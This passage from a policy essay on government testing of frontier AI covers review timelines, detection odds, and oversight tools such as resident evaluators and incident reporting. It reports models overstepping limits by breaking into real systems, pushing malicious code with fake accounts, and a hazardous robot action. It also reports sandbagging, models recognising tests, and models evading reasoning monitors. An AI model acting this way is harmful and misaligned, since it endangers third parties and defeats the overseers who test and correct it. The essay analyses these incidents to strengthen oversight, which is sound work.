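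Merger review has a different solution, which might suit frontier AI better. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger have to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may complete the deal. Officials who see a possible problem can ask for more information through a "second request", which extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. A company that answers slowly therefore delays its own deal. Officials make second requests in only about 2 or 3 per cent of cases. To stop a merger, the agencies have to go to court.

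A similar rule for AI would let an agency look briefly at every model and closely at a few. Suppose four evaluators spend 30 days on each of 30 models a year, and three of those models then get ten evaluators for another 60 days. The agency would need about 15 evaluators on average, compared with 25 if ten evaluators spent 30 days on every model. It could also spend far longer on the models that worried it most.

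In a merger review, complying with a second request can take months and cost millions, and some companies drop the deal instead. A few months could span a whole generation of AI models, so the extension would need a time limit.

When merger filings surged in 2021, the Federal Trade Commission began sending letters to companies whose waiting period had ended while its investigation was still open. It warned them that they could complete their deals at their own risk, because it might still challenge the deals later. Officials can sometimes break up a merged company, although it is difficult. They could similarly withdraw a model that runs on a company's own computers, if they had the power to order it offline.

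### Duties that wait for capacity

Lawmakers can also delay a duty until the agency is able to enforce it. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, calls this a sunrise clause, the counterpart of a sunset clause. The agency would have to show that it could do the job, for example by hiring a certain number of technical and operational staff, before anyone had to comply. Frazier usually argues for less regulation, but this proposal turns his doubts about weak agencies into a condition that an agency can meet.

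His example is again California's privacy agency. It fell behind on writing rules required by a 2020 law, so a judge delayed their enforcement. An appeals court later overturned the delay because nothing in the law required it. Companies spent months unsure whether the rules applied. With an explicit clause about missed deadlines, companies would have known, and the legislature might have been more careful about funding the agency.

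OpenAI's blueprint relies on the same idea. Mandatory evaluation would begin only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", but OpenAI does not say how to measure this or who would decide. An administration that disliked the duty could keep the centre small and then cite its size as a reason to wait. CAISI's present budget would already be too small for mandatory evaluation to begin.

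The FRONTIER Act is more exact, and starts the duty to retain a verifier a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the duty is unlikely to start less than 18 months after the bill becomes law. But the bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, and if the department never granted one, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many verifiers there were and how much work they could take on.

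Delay of this kind is more dangerous when a law also removes the rules it replaces. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that under OpenAI's plan, Congress could displace state laws years before the federal methods existed. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets of the bill's ban on state rules, which has no delayed start. Large developers would immediately have to publish a report with each new model, but they would have a year to publish their safety frameworks and even longer before a verifier checked them. During that time, California could not enforce requirements that already apply.

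Congress could close the gap between state and federal rules by ending each state duty only when the matching federal one begins. It could tie the start of the federal duty to conditions outsiders can verify, such as 25 qualified evaluators, a secure place to run models and two completed trial reviews. It could also set a date when a lighter duty begins whether or not the agency is ready. From that date, companies would have to give the agency's testers access to each new model and file their own test results. Even a small agency could receive these filings and choose which models to examine first.

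## Whether a quick review can catch a catastrophic risk

Choosing which models to examine first helps only if an examination would find the danger. Testers miss some dangers because they lack people, computing power or time, and a better-funded agency would catch those. They miss others because nobody yet has a reliable way to look for them, so an extra month or twenty extra staff would help very little.

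### The arithmetic of a short review

Suppose a new model has one serious danger, and testers who know how to look for it take τ days on average to find it (τ is the Greek letter tau). τ falls as the agency gains people, computers and ready-made tests. If the search goes on at a steady rate, the chance of finding the danger within t days is 1 − e^(−t/τ), where e is a constant of about 2.72. But present methods can find only some dangers. If c is the share they can find at all, the chance of a catch in t days is:

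c(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The table compares a small team that takes 30 days on average to find a danger with a large team that takes 10.

| | Small team, 30 days | Small team, 90 days | Large team, 30 days | Large team, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods can find every danger (c = 1) | 63% | 95% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Methods can find 60% of dangers (c = 0.6) | 38% | 57% | 57% | 60% |

The inputs are invented, so only the pattern matters. Tripling the speed of the search has the same effect as tripling the days, so the effect of the White House cutting its proposed review from 90 days to 30 depended on who was doing the testing. With c at 0.6, the cut lowers the small team's chance of catching the risk by 19 percentage points, but the large team's by only three.

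After 30 days with the large team, further searching would find almost none of what is still missing. Sixty more days add three points, while better methods that raised c from 0.6 to 0.7 would add nine or ten. An extension is therefore worth granting when testers can name the tests they still have to run. If they have finished and still doubt that their tests measure the right thing, a longer wait costs the company money and produces no new information. It would be better to release the model to a limited group or keep it on the company's own computers.

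The value of c also determines how much a clean result should reassure officials. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious danger and the tests never raise a false alarm. Officials would report a clean 30-day review by the large team as a pass whatever the value of c, but it would lower the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about half a per cent if c is 1, and only to about 4.6 per cent if c is 0.6.

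Nobody can directly observe c, the chance that testers with plenty of time would find a given fault. An institute could estimate it by having one group train hidden faults into a model and asking another group to find them. If the second group had plenty of time and found 12 of 20 faults, the estimate would be 0.6 for faults of that type. It would probably be too high, because people can plant only the faults they have thought of.

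The formula leaves out a lot. Extra staff can't always shorten a search, because an agent attempting a week-long task needs a week. The value of c also varies between dangers. It is probably highest for cyberattack, where the model either gets into the system or doesn't, and lowest for loss of control.

### What money can buy

In June 2026, before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, so the tasks could no longer measure the limit of its ability. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic before saying so with confidence. An agency can buy more tests and may be able to negotiate more time.

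Hard tests are expensive, though. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described a request to EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A test with 40 of them would cost $2 million to $4 million, at least a fifth of CAISI's yearly appropriation. One AI company suggested having its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it would mean testing a model's hacking on other people's systems.

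Test questions also have to stay out of the training data, or a high score proves little. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Elicitation takes labour too, because a prompt that brings out one model's abilities may fail on another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well on one OpenAI model. Li and colleagues instead tried all of the roughly 21,700 combinations of up to five questions from a list of 20 to find the best set for each model. On their measure, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the fixed questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. A computer can do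 this kind of search, so a better-funded office would do it better.

Repeating a test also costs money, but running it only a few times can miss faults. The British AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a team that could afford only five runs would have had a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Rarer faults need far more runs to detect. A fault that appears once in a hundred runs could still go unseen in 300, and a popular model does millions of tasks.

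### When the model recognises the test

More runs don't help if the model behaves differently whenever someone is testing it. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the British institute, collected 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which came from tests. The best model scored 0.89, which means that, given one record of each kind, it would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 89 per cent of the time. The lowest score was 0.76, and in each of the three families of closed models the newest scored highest.

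A model that recognizes a test may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. It may also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it can, so that testers underrate its abilities.

However, a model that can recognise tests doesn't necessarily act on that ability. Li and colleagues measured only the ability and described efforts to measure models' tendency to act on it as "nascent". *EvalDetectBench* also found a bias that may have affected earlier work. Every model that judged the records rated those produced by Claude models as more like real use, and which model produced a record explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect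 of test awareness they measure.

*SayDo* (2026), a November benchmark in which models control simulated robots, gives some idea of the size of the effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. The two other open models in the study also did better when they suspected a test. The difference may partly reflect which tasks aroused suspicion, and the researchers saw no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it carried out a hazardous pour because it guessed that the testers wanted it to.

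If the rate of misbehaviour fell from 39 to 24 per cent, anyone who ran the test more than a few times would still see the danger. They would underestimate how often the model misbehaves, but they would know that it does. A newer model that never misbehaves in the test is a harder case.

OpenAI reported such a result for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That may be a real improvement. But Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of test awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra samples when the model was reasoning at high effort. Apollo's tests were different, so its finding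 doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its target in OpenAI's test, but it makes that result harder to trust.

OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, to explain how this test related to the model's training. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The November card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, recorded more signs of test awareness, and in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers mostly detect awareness by reading that reasoning, so c could fall as models improve, even if the tests stay the same.

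The 43 runs by Britain's AISI show the opposite distortion. Mythos 5 had internet access, which was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The model had reasoned that the people involved were part of the simulation, which could make its behavior seem excusable. AISI (2026) says that nobody came to real harm.

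*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that excuse by rebuilding the exercise in a closed simulation. The model again often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. The investigators sensibly advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

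Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Two of the most experienced testing teams in the world could not settle this, and a deadline of 90 days instead of 30 would not have helped.

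The most promising way to settle such questions is to examine the model's internals. In work that Li and colleagues cite, researchers found internal signals associated with test awareness, strengthened or weakened them, and saw safety-related behaviour change. Testers need the model's weights to do this, and CAISI has no secure place to keep the most sensitive weights. So c depends partly on what access a company gives testers.

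### What METR could conclude

METR reviewed Anthropic's models several times in 2026 with very different levels of access, and its confidence depended heavily on what it could see.

METR's quickest reviews came just before a launch. In September it had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and could read the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic also had the chance to edit the summary. A government office with a 30-day limit and few staff would probably work in much the same way.

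*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

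The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and its July models posed low risk. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were still too limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

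This is the closest thing to an outside verdict on loss of control, and it is worrying for review at release because the reviewers were reassured by limited capability, which is changing fast. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. An official who cleared a model in July because it was too weak to do much harm could not clear its successor for the same reason.

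METR had far more access for the November assessment, including extensive private data, and reached a sharper conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and that the August report had understated the acceleration.

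Outsiders can also find weaknesses in a company's argument by reading it closely. In May METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic planned to revise the text.

### What happens outside the review

Some dangers can begin before release, while a company's own staff are using a model with few of the restrictions that customers face. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was unreleased. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company judged that a misaligned model was less likely to cause catastrophic harm when used by customers than when used by the company itself. If that is right, a review before launch covers the less dangerous use of a model.

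The incidents of 2026 support this view. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face while running a hacking evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The British incident happened during an official test, and the British institute has since tightened the security of its test systems. Testing a model for danger is itself a dangerous use of it, so an agency that wants to do more testing has to pay for secure test systems as well as testers.

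A review can also miss risks from tools added later. In Anthropic's four cases the tester had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setting had connected it to the open internet, which turned a harmless exercise into a break-in. A company makes a much larger change when it deliberately gives a model a browser, a long-term memory, permission to spend money or control of laboratory equipment. Test results from one environment may not carry over to another. In *SayDo* the models suspected a test in 19 per cent of the hazardous episodes that involved a single exchange, but in only 6 per cent of those where they controlled the robot step by step.

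Congress could require a shorter second review whenever a company adds a tool from a published list. The agency would need to keep its tests from the first review and be able to rerun them within days. This works for tools the developer adds, but customers also build their own, and the developer may not know what they have built.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can recall them after release. If one release in ten had a serious danger, 30 releases a year would include three dangerous ones. The large team from the earlier example, whose methods find 60 per cent of dangers, would miss 1.3 a year on average. If those were open models, people could go on making them more dangerous for years by adding tools or training away the safeguards.

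Anyone can test an open-weight model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, and can look inside it for signs of test awareness. People may therefore be more likely to find a danger in an open model than in a closed one. But the White House framework leaves open models out, so the government's search would usually start only after release.

### What has to go with the review

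Continuous access, incident reporting and a power to withdraw hosted models would each cover something that a review at release misses.

| | What it can catch | What the government needs | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous access | Harm from internal use, sudden gains in ability | Resident experts with security clearances and a legal right to stay | Use outside the company |
| Incident reporting | Faults that appear only in real use | Investigators and a right to see records | Harm nobody has noticed |
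| Withdrawal of hosted models | Dangers found after release | Legal authority and people who can reproduce a fault quickly | Downloaded copies |

Anthropic began an experiment with continuous access in 2026. That September Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company permanently host outside evaluators, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, described the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

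The developer can still redact what reviewers publish. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the November assessment, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its conclusions freely and disclose that material had been redacted, but readers had to trust METR about the evidence they couldn't see.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can take back whatever authority METR has. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor in the same way. But the arrangement can reveal problems that a launch review would miss. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August only because it was assembling records to share with METR.

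A government version would avoid the problem of revocable access. Six officials at each of the five leading developers, 30 in all, would cost $10.5 million a year at IFP's figure for a specialist. That is slightly more than CAISI's whole appropriation but a tiny fraction of what the developers spend. The officials would have to move between companies every year or two, because people who share an office with the engineers they supervise tend to adopt their views. A writer who helped assemble an earlier evaluation team concluded with regret in Tech Policy Press that the team had needed to work inside and alongside the laboratories but had neither the money nor the access.

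Incident reporting looks cheaper because companies do most of the work, but a company can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents. The search missed a group of records containing a fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simple scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own testing.

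A reporting law should therefore require companies to keep records, search them, and report what they find. The government would need a small office that takes reports from both victims and developers. Such an office might have matched Hugging Face's intruder to OpenAI's test sooner than either company could alone. The government would also need the legal right to demand company records and investigators who can read them. Checking a company's records with its own AI is a sensible way to handle millions of files, but officials should recheck a sample with a different model.

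The power to withdraw a hosted model limits the damage from what a quick review misses. Commerce showed in June that it could force a withdrawal within hours, though it had little evidence of its own. To use this power well, the government needs a standing group of testers who can reproduce a reported fault within a day or two, check whether rival models have it too, and say what the company must fix. The testers also need to know who depends on the model, because switching it off could disrupt a hospital that uses it. A withdrawal order would have to cover copies the company runs for its own staff, or the model could go on doing damage inside the company.
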